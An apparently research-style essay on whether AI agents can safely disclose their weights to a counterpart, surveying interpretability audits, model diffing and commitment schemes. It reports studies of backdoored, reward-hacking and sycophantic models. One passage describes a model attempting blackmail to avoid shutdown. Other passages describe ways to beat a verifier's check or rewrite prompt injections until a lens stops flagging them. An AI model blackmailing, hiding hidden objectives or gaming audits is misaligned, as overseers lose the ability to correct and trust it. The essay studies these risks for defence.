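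They also tested *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Two were malicious (one always lies, the other runs a scam) and two were harmless (one talks as if to a child, the other is gloomy). Given one of each kind, Astra identified the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. When the malicious adapter misbehaved only after a keyword, Astra was right in 13 of 32 cases at one reasoning-effort setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, which is no better than chance.

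Astra never found a trigger or described what a malicious model does. In its ten perfect runs, it noticed that training had changed the values of a few rare tokens in one model but not in the other. It took these tokens for the trigger, but they were probably left over from the gibberish.

Astra in effect cleared the harmless adapter in 72% of the pairs and the malicious one in 28%. That is a ratio of about 2.6, and B needs at least six. B's task is also harder, because B won't have a harmless counterpart to compare with A, or a guarantee that one of the two is malicious.

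### When the reader falls back on guesses

Kundu ran similar tests with Claude Opus 5.5 on other networks and added controls. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. In 6 of 6 runs, it also told a *sycophantic* language model, one trained to flatter and agree with its users, from an honest one. Astra hadn't managed this in MIT's four attempts with weights alone, though Claude too had only two models to choose from.

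Claude did badly on questions about training data. Kundu showed it the middle layers of three models that had learned Python, Japanese in Roman letters, and English, and it answered "English" in all 15 runs. When asked what some simple control networks do, it mostly named the standard test problem with the same number of inputs and outputs. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) raises the same worry about image classifiers, since 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs suggest CIFAR-10 even to someone who hasn't read the weights. Choosing the most likely answer works well on ordinary networks but is a poor way to audit, because a hidden plan to betray one partner is never the most likely answer.

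Size is another obstacle. In the most compact format that Kundu measured, each weight takes about 2.6 tokens, so one of AuditBench's models, with 70 billion weights, would take about 180 billion. At the price Kundu paid, reading them once would cost about $730,000. That might be affordable for a very large deal, but no model can hold so much text at once, so a reader of large networks needs a tool that condenses them first.

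### Words that a model is ready to say

Researchers at Anthropic published a promising one in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the *Jacobian lens*. Like the logit lens, it turns the activations in a middle layer into a ranked list of words, but it also estimates what the remaining layers would do:

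J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = W · J · h

Here h is the list of activations in the middle layer at one position in the text, and h_final is the list in the last layer at that position or any later one. The derivative is a table of how much each number in h_final moves when each number in h moves slightly. Gurnee and colleagues average this table over 1,000 samples of text, which leaves the effects that hold in general. W is the matrix that the model itself uses to score words. (The full method also rescales the numbers before applying W.)

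Suppose a model has two activations per layer, and W uses the first as the score for "accept" and the second as the score for "refuse". Halfway through, the activations h are (3, 1), so the logit lens ranks "accept" first. If the later layers usually swap the two numbers, J is the table that swaps them, so J · h is (1, 3) and the Jacobian lens ranks "refuse" first. Because J also covers later positions, the Jacobian lens can list words that the model is not about to say but might say if the subject came up. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these words to the thoughts a person can describe, rather than the brain activity that adjusts the person's posture.

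In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that the executive about to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words from its activations. After that, the model remarked that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of another 180 runs. An honest B could do the same with its copy of A to see how A behaves when it no longer recognises a test.

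The lens also did well on the model from the original auditing game, whose hidden objective is to get high ratings from the system that grades it. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared when the lens was applied to an ordinary model, and the logit lens found neither in the model with the hidden objective. On a second model, trained to cheat on programming tasks, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick" for ordinary coding requests but nothing suspicious on other subjects, so B would still have to bring up the right subject.

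Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He was very impressed by the hidden-objective result, but suspects that training a model on one narrow subject can make it think about that subject all the time. A similar effect misled Cywiński and colleagues in their first draft. He also thinks the blackmail experiment may partly show what happens when a model can't say certain words, rather than when it stops believing it is being tested.

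The lens's bigger limitation for a deal is that it produces words without the relations between them. A list with "promise", "broken" and "secretly" doesn't show who will break the promise, and a cautious partner might produce the same list as a cheat. The lens was also weaker when an AI investigator used it to judge precise claims about what a model was thinking. On a case of reward hacking, the investigator scored 4.5 out of 10 with the lens and 10 with a tool that describes activations in sentences, though that tool had also supplied the answers that counted as correct. Gurnee and colleagues add that well-practised behaviour may bypass these words, and that some plans have no one-word name.

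Anyone who holds the weights can build a Jacobian lens with little compute and data. Nanda's group built one for a model with 397 billion weights in about an hour on eight chips, using only four samples of text. Disclosure therefore gives B an instrument that it couldn't build through A's chat window. But B still doesn't know how often the lens would pass a faulty model, because researchers have so far tested it on only a handful of models with known faults.

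### Whom does progress help?

One argument is that better tools must favour verifiers, because attackers already succeed so often that they have little left to gain. The illustration supports this. Suppose a hostile B could break A in 40% of attempts without the weights and in 90% with them, the increase of 0.5 assumed earlier. Perfect understanding of A could add at most another 0.1, so A would lose at most 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.6. If the same progress lowered the false pass rate of an honest B's check from 0.20 to 0.15, A would gain 9.5.

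Even in the worst case, where the weights raise a hostile B's chance of success from 0% to 100%, A's expected loss is 6, which is less than 9.5. With these numbers, disclosure is worthwhile whenever the check is good enough, no matter how much the tools help attackers.

The argument is weaker for an agent that is hard to break. If A has hardened itself and the weights raise B's chance of breaking it only from 0.1 to 0.2, attackers have plenty of room to improve. If a new tool raised that chance to 0.7, A would lose another 3. Such progress only hurts A until checks reach B's threshold.

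A hostile B also has more time than an honest B, which must decide with the tools it has on the day of the deal. The hostile B can keep the file and study it with any tool invented later. Weights that look safe to disclose in 2026 may be easy to read in 2029, which matters as long as A, or a related model that shares its weaknesses, is still in use. An agent that expects fast progress in interpretability therefore has a reason to delay disclosure, because the check would be better and a rival would have less time to study the weights with better tools while they are still relevant.

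### Repairing the network first

An owner can also use interpretability to find and fix faults before showing anyone the weights. Language models have already repaired small networks this way. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra a network that drives a simulated car into a ramp and stalls. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. In Kundu's replication, Claude repaired two policies that had a 0% success rate. The first had failed to get a car up a hill, and its success rate rose to 100%. The second had only made a lunar lander hover, and its success rate rose to 85.6%.

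In both of Kundu's cases, the repaired network follows a textbook solution, which nobody has for an honest negotiator that can't be fooled. The repairs also started from a fault the owner already knew about, whereas the danger in disclosure is a fault that only the rival finds. KataGo's developers knew exactly what the ring attack looked like, but their fixes didn't stop the next variation.

A repair can also improve the results without removing the cause. Astra raised the score of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. Astra traced this habit to one direction in the activations and changed 0.016% of the weights to remove it. Kundu's Claude got a similar improvement on the same model, from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%, by adjusting only the final step, where the model picks its words. About a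 third of that gain came from making the choice of words more random. Both edits stopped the loops, but neither made the model better at mathematics. According to Goworek and colleagues, another reviewer found that the MIT gain shrinks sharply when the model samples its words differently. An owner who tests a repair under only one setting could therefore disclose a model that still has the old fault.

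Dishonest owners can use these methods too. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" began to appear in the lens. Removing those words from the activations undid most of the improvement. But the experiment also shows that an owner can change what the lens displays by choosing what to train the model to say. A dishonest owner could keep training until the lens displayed such words even though the model behaved dishonestly.

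B estimates its false pass rate from agents whose makers weren't trying to beat B's check. If the check is a published method, A's owner can run it in advance and keep adjusting the network until it passes, which would undermine that estimate. B is better off keeping at least part of its method secret, although A then has to hand over its weights without knowing what B will do with them.

### A map for the attacker

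Interpretability has already helped people build attacks on image classifiers. In 2019, Shan Carter and colleagues published *Activation Atlas*, a way of charting the features a classifier responds to. Their chart of one network suggested that it recognised great white sharks partly by something that looked like the stitching on a baseball. When the researchers pasted a baseball onto a picture of a grey whale, the network called it a great white shark. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries Are Interpretability Tools* (2022), Stephen Casper and colleagues searched for whole features that fool a classifier, instead of tiny changes to pixels. They used what they found to design attacks that work by pasting one natural picture into another.

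An attack of this kind is more useful than scattered pixel changes because it still works when the camera angle changes, and people can understand it and carry it out by hand. The Go player who learned the ring from an attacking program's games used it by hand to beat programs that the attacking program could hardly beat.

A hostile B might use the Jacobian lens in a similar way. When Claude Opus 4.5 read some made-up search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", although the model's reply didn't mention noticing anything. Someone trying to deceive A could run drafts of a message through the copy and keep rewriting until the lens no longer showed such words. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar for honest reasons when they compared test questions with versions rewritten to look like real use. On all 11 sets, the rewriting lowered the lens's score for recognising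 a test. Both a verifier building convincing tests and a swindler trying to deceive A need this kind of rewriting.

I doubt that better interpretability would much change the chance of a successful attack on agents that are already easy to break. As with KataGo, an attacker can usually find a weakness without first being able to explain it. Interpretability should matter more against hardened agents, where blind search takes a lot of compute, and against agents that B can approach only once.

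### Secrets and the worst acceptable price

A tool that shows B whether A plans to cheat will also show B other things that A would rather keep private. Gurnee and colleagues tested seven prompts in which a user asks a model to think of an item in some category and not reveal it yet. The lens typically ranked the item that the model later named at or near the top while the model was still reading the request. It also picked up intermediate results that the model did not write down when doing sums. It may likewise reveal an agent's lowest acceptable price, which the agent has calculated but not disclosed.

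B can find that price without interpretability if it has a copy with the same instructions as the real agent. It can offer the copy 500 coins, then 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten offers are enough to find the lowest acceptable price between 0 and 1,000 to within a coin. A could keep its limit in private instructions, but an honest B may demand those instructions before it trusts the agent. Interpretability would also reveal the reasons behind the price, such as a debt due next week, and secrets that haggling would not bring out.

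This exposure can leave A worse off even if B is honest and the check works perfectly. In the illustration, A gains 10 from the deal. Once B knows that A would settle for almost nothing, it can offer terms that leave A with 1. A's expected gain from disclosing is then 0.95 × 1 − 3, a loss of about 2. A has to keep at least 3.2 of the 10 to break even.

The obvious defence is to agree on the terms before opening the file, so that B's check decides only whether the deal goes ahead. This should work for a single trade if B can't use the check as an excuse to renegotiate the price. It works less well for agents that will bargain again, and it doesn't suit Dai's merger, where the terms may depend on what each side finds in the other's network.

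If both agents disclose and have equally good interpretability tools, neither has the advantage, and they may reach deals they would otherwise miss. Two traders who hide their limits sometimes fail to agree on a price that would have suited both, which is one of the problems Dai wanted merging to solve. But agents rarely have equally good tools, and the one with better tools would get better terms.

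### Do readable networks also resist attack?

All of this assumes that reading a network and breaking it are separate skills. But *superposition* may make a network both harder to read and easier to break. In superposition, a layer holds more concepts than it has activations, so the directions for different concepts can't all be at right angles and overlap slightly.

Suppose a layer has 100 activations and represents 1,000 concepts, and the directions for any two concepts typically overlap by about 0.1, positively or negatively. A accepts an offer when its reading for "paid in full" reaches 1. An attacker can't fake the payment, but it can write a message that activates 20 unrelated concepts at a strength of 0.5 each, chosen because their directions overlap positively with "paid in full". These overlaps add 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading, so A accepts.

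The same overlap misleads a verifier. If B measures "paid in full" in A's activations, B also gets a reading of 1 for something that isn't there. A network with less superposition would therefore be harder to attack and easier for a verifier to interpret.

Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis argued for a connection between superposition and vulnerability to attack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). They found that changing the amount of superposition in small artificial networks changed how well the networks resisted attack. Training networks to resist attack also changed their superposition, both in these small networks and in ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). They also showed that the arrangement of a network's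 features predicts which attacks will work, which helps explain why an attack on one network often works on another with similar training.

Whether better interpretability favours disclosure depends on how the network becomes readable. An owner could train a network with less superposition, which would improve both B's check and A's defences. But superposition lets a network pack many concepts into a limited space, so reducing it would probably make the network less capable, much as adversarial training reduces accuracy. Alternatively, someone could leave the network unchanged and build a better dictionary of its directions. B could then read A more accurately, but A would be as easy to fool as before, and the dictionary would list overlaps useful to an attacker. The tools described so far, including sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, are of this second kind, so we shouldn't expect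 recent progress in reading networks to make agents any safer to disclose.

The evidence for the connection comes mainly from toy networks and image classifiers, and Reznik and colleagues' pictures showed that robust networks don't necessarily respond to images as people do. Superposition is probably one of several causes of adversarial weakness. The ring attack on KataGo seems to work because the program never learned a particular rule, rather than because concepts interfere with each other, though nobody has settled that.

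### How good will the tools get?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that his company's goal was for interpretability to be able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. About ten days later, Nanda published an essay titled *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argued that a tool that finds no deception may have missed it, and that researchers' methods are too imperfect to rule this out. He didn't expect black-box methods to be reliable either, and wanted to use interpretability as one safeguard among several.

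Amodei and Nanda have each kept roughly to their views. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that the special value of looking inside a model is that it could, in principle, show what the model would do in situations nobody can test, which is what a verifier needs. Six months later, Gurnee and colleagues at his company were more cautious. They recommend the Jacobian lens for flagging suspicious behaviour, but "do not feel comfortable" claiming that it is enough for monitoring a model. Nanda, in his July 2026 review, expected it to be useful for coming up with explanations of odd behaviour and less useful for confirming them. He predicted many false alarms, and said that almost no existing technique can reliably flag everything important. When Astra's weight reading appeared in November, he wrote in a post that Goworek and colleagues cite that it was surprisingly capable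 interpretability research of the old-fashioned kind, not "anything spooky".

Nanda's argument is stronger so far, but he is addressing a harder problem than B's. B needs to catch at least 84% of deceptive agents, not every one, while clearing 95% of honest ones, and it can walk away whenever it is unsure. A toolkit that Nanda would rightly call unreliable could still meet that standard.

Anthropic could also meet Amodei's target without helping B. A tool that finds 70% of problems finds most of them but would still be too weak for the deal in the illustration. Anthropic will test its tools mainly on its own models, which it has no reason to disguise and for which it has the training data and every earlier version. B has only one file, from a rival who may have prepared it to hide problems.

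The pace of improvement is the best reason to expect more. Goworek and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 identified 28 of 29 small networks correctly. If auditing improved half as fast, the failures of small auditing agents in 2025 and 2026 would soon be poor evidence of what B can do. Goworek and colleagues also expect AI agents to take over much of the repetitive inspection that existing tools involve, such as going through the millions of features in a sparse autoencoder, and this wouldn't require superhuman skill.

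The networks that B has to read are also changing. Language models now do much of their hardest reasoning in written text that anyone can follow. Nanda expects larger models to do more of it within a single pass through the network, which could hide the most important steps. Models may also come to reason in activations that don't correspond to words, which could make a lens that translates activations into vocabulary much less useful. So A may be harder to read in 2028 than in 2026, even if B's tools are far better.

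## Could an agent disclose something more useful to a verifier than to an adversary?

Agent A could also disclose something other than the network it runs. The ideal disclosure would give an honest B the evidence it needs without giving a hostile B its main need, a copy of A to practise on. In the illustration, the evidence must be something that trustworthy agents can produce at least six times as often as untrustworthy ones.

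### Building a new agent together

In the merger that Dai proposed, two agents together build a *successor agent* that pursues an agreed compromise between their goals. Each side has to verify only the successor, and only while they are building it.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this could work. Suppose two players each send a program to a construction service that both trust. The service builds one machine for each distinct program, and each player decides whether to hand its move to a machine. Both players send the program "cooperate if both players have handed their moves to this machine, and otherwise defect". If both hand over their moves, each gets a payoff of 2. If only one does, the machine defects and the player who held back gets at most 1. Both players know what the machine runs because they watched the service build it, but neither has learned anything about how the other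 thinks.

The game is easy because both players can read the program. If the successor is a trained network, they can agree only on the training data, the objective (the score that training tries to improve), the architecture and the random seed. Both can watch the training, but they still have to work out what goal it produces.

They may not be able to tell from the data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied a language model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, and others that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. Somebody checking the number lists for bias would have found nothing about cats. If A and B each supply half of the successor's data, either could try to hide a preference in its half this way.

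Joint construction makes some checks easier. B can train a second successor without A's data and compare the two. By comparing models' internals, Sun and colleagues found the poisoned task every time once the auditor had several clean models with similar training, and a shared recipe lets both sides make such models. But each one requires another training run, and a smaller version may not learn the same preferences.

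An adversary has a complete copy of the successor, though it learns nothing about the original agents' weights and gains little by breaking those agents once they have given everything to the successor. If A secretly keeps some money or a copy of itself, it can search for the successor's mistakes in private and then exploit them. B also risks much more than in a single deal, because everything it owned now depends on a network whose goal it can't read.

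Dai also considered agents that can't merge but can modify themselves. They could all adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party checking that they did. Dai noticed that this might stop working once only two groups were left, because no third party would remain. This approach also requires someone to verify existing agents, which the successor was supposed to avoid.

A successor therefore lets the agents know which network is running, but not what its goals are. It suits agents that can write their successor as a program both can read. Agents that have to train it still need to audit it, though they can do so under better conditions than usual.

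### What changed since the base model

Many agents' owners start with a base model that somebody else published and *fine-tune* it, or train it further for a particular purpose. If B already trusts the base model, it only needs to find out what the fine-tuning changed.

Minder and colleagues' method runs both models on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and records the activations in a middle layer. For each of the first five positions in the text, it calculates

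δ = average of (h_tuned − h_base)

where h_tuned and h_base are the two models' activations at that position. Suppose a layer has two activations, and three unrelated texts give these results:

| Text | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2.9, 1.1) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| 2 | (0, 3) | (1.1, 2.9) | (1.1, −0.1) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |

The average difference is (1, 0). Fine-tuning has raised the first activation by about 1, whatever the text is about. Minder and colleagues interpreted such differences by turning them into lists of words with the logit lens and a related method. They also added a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions, and a model trained on false facts about baking started writing about cakes.

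They gave the results to an AI agent built on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had been trained to do. The agent could also question both models. A second language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Found the broad subject (2 or more) | Got most details (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
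| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The first row is the most relevant to disclosure because that agent had no access to the models. It saw lists of words, along with altered and unaltered answers to 20 questions. If A sent B a report like this instead of its weights, a hostile B would learn roughly what A's training was about but couldn't run A or calculate a gradient. Sending the complete difference between A's weights and the base model's wouldn't protect A, because B could add it to the base model's weights and get A. B would need proof that the report was accurate, either from someone both sides trust or from the cryptographic methods that tie a reply to a network.

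Unfortunately, A could easily remove the traces. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns baking, a model can do better in training by always leaning towards baking. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2. Some models then learned the false facts less well, but a dishonest owner would probably accept that. Fine-tuning in the style of ordinary chat training left little or no trace, even though nobody was trying to hide anything.

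Another way to compare the two models is to learn a single dictionary of features for both. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) does this and reserves part of the dictionary for features they don't share. It found a feature behind the trained behaviour in all ten test models, compared with six for an earlier dictionary method. These models were again narrowly trained, so the result doesn't show that the method would catch an owner who had mixed other data into the training.

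B could also compare the two models' answers without access to their internals. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of describing the differences between models, using pairs of answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences, groups similar ones and summarises them. In the other, a separate model reads the answers, and a sparse autoencoder shows which of that reader's features are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. The two methods predicted differences on new prompts about equally well. Both methods also revealed that a model trained on risky financial advice gives harmful advice, although this showed up in only 3.4% of cases.

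These results don't show that simple methods can match the activation differences, because neither method used the internals of the models it compared. Both also failed on a model that secretly assumes its user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues found that the model never expressed this assumption in its answers to their prompts, so comparing those answers could not have revealed it. A gives up almost nothing in this kind of check if B can already talk to it, but the check misses behaviour that ordinary conversation doesn't bring out.

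For the comparison with a base model to be meaningful, A has to say which base it started from. This also exposes A, independently of the report, because a hostile B can then practise attacks on the base, which may share many of A's weaknesses.

### One number for how alike two agents are

A verifier may not need to know A's goal. If A and B make decisions the same way, B can expect A to cooperate whenever B would. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that see only one number, a noisy measure of how different they are.

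In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold, then sees a difference equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. It cooperates if that difference is no larger than its own threshold.

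If both choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.9 to get away with some defection. The gap is now 0.1, so A cooperates only when its random number is at most 0.8, and it defects 20% of the time. B still has a threshold of 1, but it also sees the gap, so it defects 10% of the time. A gains 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 from its own defection and loses 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 from B's, for a net loss of 0.1. With the payoffs used earlier, where mutual cooperation is worth 2, A would break even.

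Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a single number measuring how much the agents differ can support every cooperative outcome that full transparency supports, if the right measure is used. They also prove that, under some natural conditions on the measure, the best stable outcome in games like this gives both players the same payoff, which would leave the agents less to bargain over.

They then trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated version of the game. Networks that started from random weights ended up defecting in all 26 runs. Next, the researchers taught networks to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random opponents before letting them play each other. In 26 of 28 runs, the pairs settled on partial cooperation. On average, they gained a little more than half of what full cooperation would have added.

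The number gives an adversary much less than a weight file does, but if B learns that A is nearly identical to it, B can look for A's weaknesses in its own weights. The larger problem is who supplies the number. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a mediator, or evidence that both agents came from the same code, but they leave open how to build a credible measure. A treacherous A could match B in every decision the measure covers and still act differently in a crucial decision it doesn't cover.

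Language models don't seem to examine similarity scores very carefully. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores.

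In a later test of five models, the prompt said that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how an opponent will play. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated the score as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. The models also overestimated similarity when they judged it themselves from an opponent's answers and reasoning. On a set of very hard exam questions, their answers differed so much that they defected almost every time when given the measured score, but they cooperated far more often when they used their own estimates.

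Kundu and colleagues warn that somebody could manipulate agents with invented similarity scores. An adversary would need only a convincing claim to be like A, not A's weights. Many of the models they tested were small, and stronger ones may be harder to manipulate. But for now, a similarity score that nobody can check may help an adversary more than a verifier.

### Disclosure on condition

A could also keep its secrets until B has bound itself to use them fairly. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example that closely resembles disclosing weights. Two countries are about to fight over territory. The first offers a split but doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. The second also has a weak point in one of two places. The first would gain by attacking the right place but would lose more by attacking the wrong one,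 so it won't guess.

If the first country thinks the second is probably weak, it makes a low offer. A strong second country rejects the offer, and they go to war. The second country could avoid the war by letting inspectors see its army, but the inspectors would also see its army's weak point. So it keeps them out, and both countries suffer losses in the war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that discloses the information only to a counterpart whose own device is committed to the agreed response, in this case a fair split and no sneak attack. Any other counterpart learns nothing and faces a punishment. They prove that such devices can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could expect if the others tried to minimize its payoff, including efficient outcomes. They also give a version for ordinary programs, based on Oesterheld's method of sometimes cooperating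 without running the opponent's program.

The proof assumes that players can make disclosures that can't be false and commitments they can't break, abilities that DiGiovanni and Clifton call "inaccessible to current systems". Neural networks add another difficulty, because A has to check that B is committed to fair use before A shows its weights. If that commitment is in B's network, A has to read B's weights first, and B has the same reason as A to refuse to show them.

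The commitment therefore has to come from something simpler than either network. B could put down a deposit that a short program pays to A if B breaks the terms, although A would have to prove that an attack came from B. Or A could load its weights into a sealed machine that runs B's check, reports only "pass" or "fail" and then deletes the weights. B would get the same evidence as from holding the weights, at least for checks it can prepare in advance. If the seal held, A's expected loss would fall from 3 in the illustration to almost zero, and offering the check would be worthwhile even if A doubted that the result would satisfy B.

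A sealed machine would also let B keep its method secret, so A's owner couldn't train the network to pass. But a hostile B could write a "check" that reports "pass" whenever A's lowest acceptable price is below 500 coins, then repeat it with other amounts until it knew the price. A would want to read the check before it runs, but that would reveal B's method. They could instead limit B to a single run or let someone they both trust read the check. Whoever houses the machine might also break the seal, since a circuit board costing under $200 defeated Intel's protections.

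### A network built to be readable

The remaining option is for A to use a network that B can understand. GPT-6 Astra wrote one when the MIT group asked it for a network that plays Breakout, a game in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks. Astra wrote all 20,486 weights in a single reply, without running any code, and the network scored 517. A network of the same design that the group trained in the usual way scored 25. Goworek and colleagues think this was a weak comparison because better-tuned training has done much better elsewhere.

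Only 815 of Astra's weights are nonzero. Goworek and colleagues gave the file and the game's rules to Claude Opus 5.5 and, separately, to Astra, and told them to translate the network into Python without running it. Opus finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tested. The network ignores the bricks. Two of its units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there.

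This is close to ideal for a verifier, because B could read the program, see what A does in every situation and perhaps prove things about it. But the network is readable because Astra worked out a strategy first and then turned it into weights. For a task like this, A could simply disclose code. Every model that Goworek and colleagues tested scored higher with programs than with the networks it wrote.

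The approach fails when nobody can write the strategy as rules. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, again without training.

| Method | Digits recognised |
|---|---|
| Network written by Astra, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Trained network of the same design | 96.7% |

Astra's networks recognised most zeros and ones but only about a fifth of the nines. Understanding a rival's messages is much more like recognising digits than like playing Breakout, so a negotiator written this way would probably negotiate poorly.

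Developers can instead train a network to be easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. The researchers then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well, and the one for quotation marks had nine connections.

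*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a large fraction of the weights in such models can be explained one by one. Many of these are zeros, which need no explanation, but it also finds clear meanings for a substantial share of the rest. It doesn't find this in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and think sparse models are unlikely to match the best ordinary ones. An agent with this much computation would usually do better to use it for a stronger but unreadable network, unless the deal was very valuable and fairly simple.

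A might try to avoid this drawback by keeping its ordinary network and disclosing a sparse model trained to imitate it. Gao and colleagues have linked pairs of models in this way, so that changing a feature in the sparse one produces a similar change in the ordinary one. Their results are preliminary and cover simple coding tasks. B would also have to know that the imitation is accurate in the rare situation where A might cheat.

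### Is a readable agent easier to exploit?

Reading a network can help someone fool it. One of Gao and colleagues' sparse models predicts whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and writes two if the average is high enough.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cut-off is an average of 0.15 opening brackets per token. A list inside another list has two opening brackets, so after ten tokens the average is 0.2 and the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the list is 40 tokens long, the average is only 0.05 and the model wrongly writes one. An attacker can also make the model write two closing brackets after a simple list by putting a stray opening bracket in a comment before it. Gao and colleagues made both attacks work after they understood the mechanism.

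The attack with long lists also worked on ordinary models of similar ability, so the sparse model's readability didn't cause the weakness but made it easier to find. Anyone who read the sparse model also learned how to fool the ordinary ones. An agent that discloses a readable network could therefore help an adversary attack related networks that are harder to read.

Still, readability probably helps the verifier more, because an attacker can often manage without understanding the network. The owner of a readable network can also look for weaknesses before a rival does, and has a better chance of fixing the cause than KataGo's developers had. But readability doesn't remove weaknesses by itself. Astra's Breakout network is readable, yet it scored almost nothing when the researchers turned the board upside down or swapped left and right.

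A may not need to be fully readable. It could use an ordinary network to read messages and draft offers, and a short program to decide when to release the payment. B would inspect only the program and could prove that it pays whenever the goods have arrived. A hostile B would learn the payment rule but get no copy of the network that negotiates. This protects B only if the program uses information B can check, such as the shipping company's records. If the program relies on A's unreadable network for this information, the network can block the payment by falsely reporting that the goods haven't arrived.
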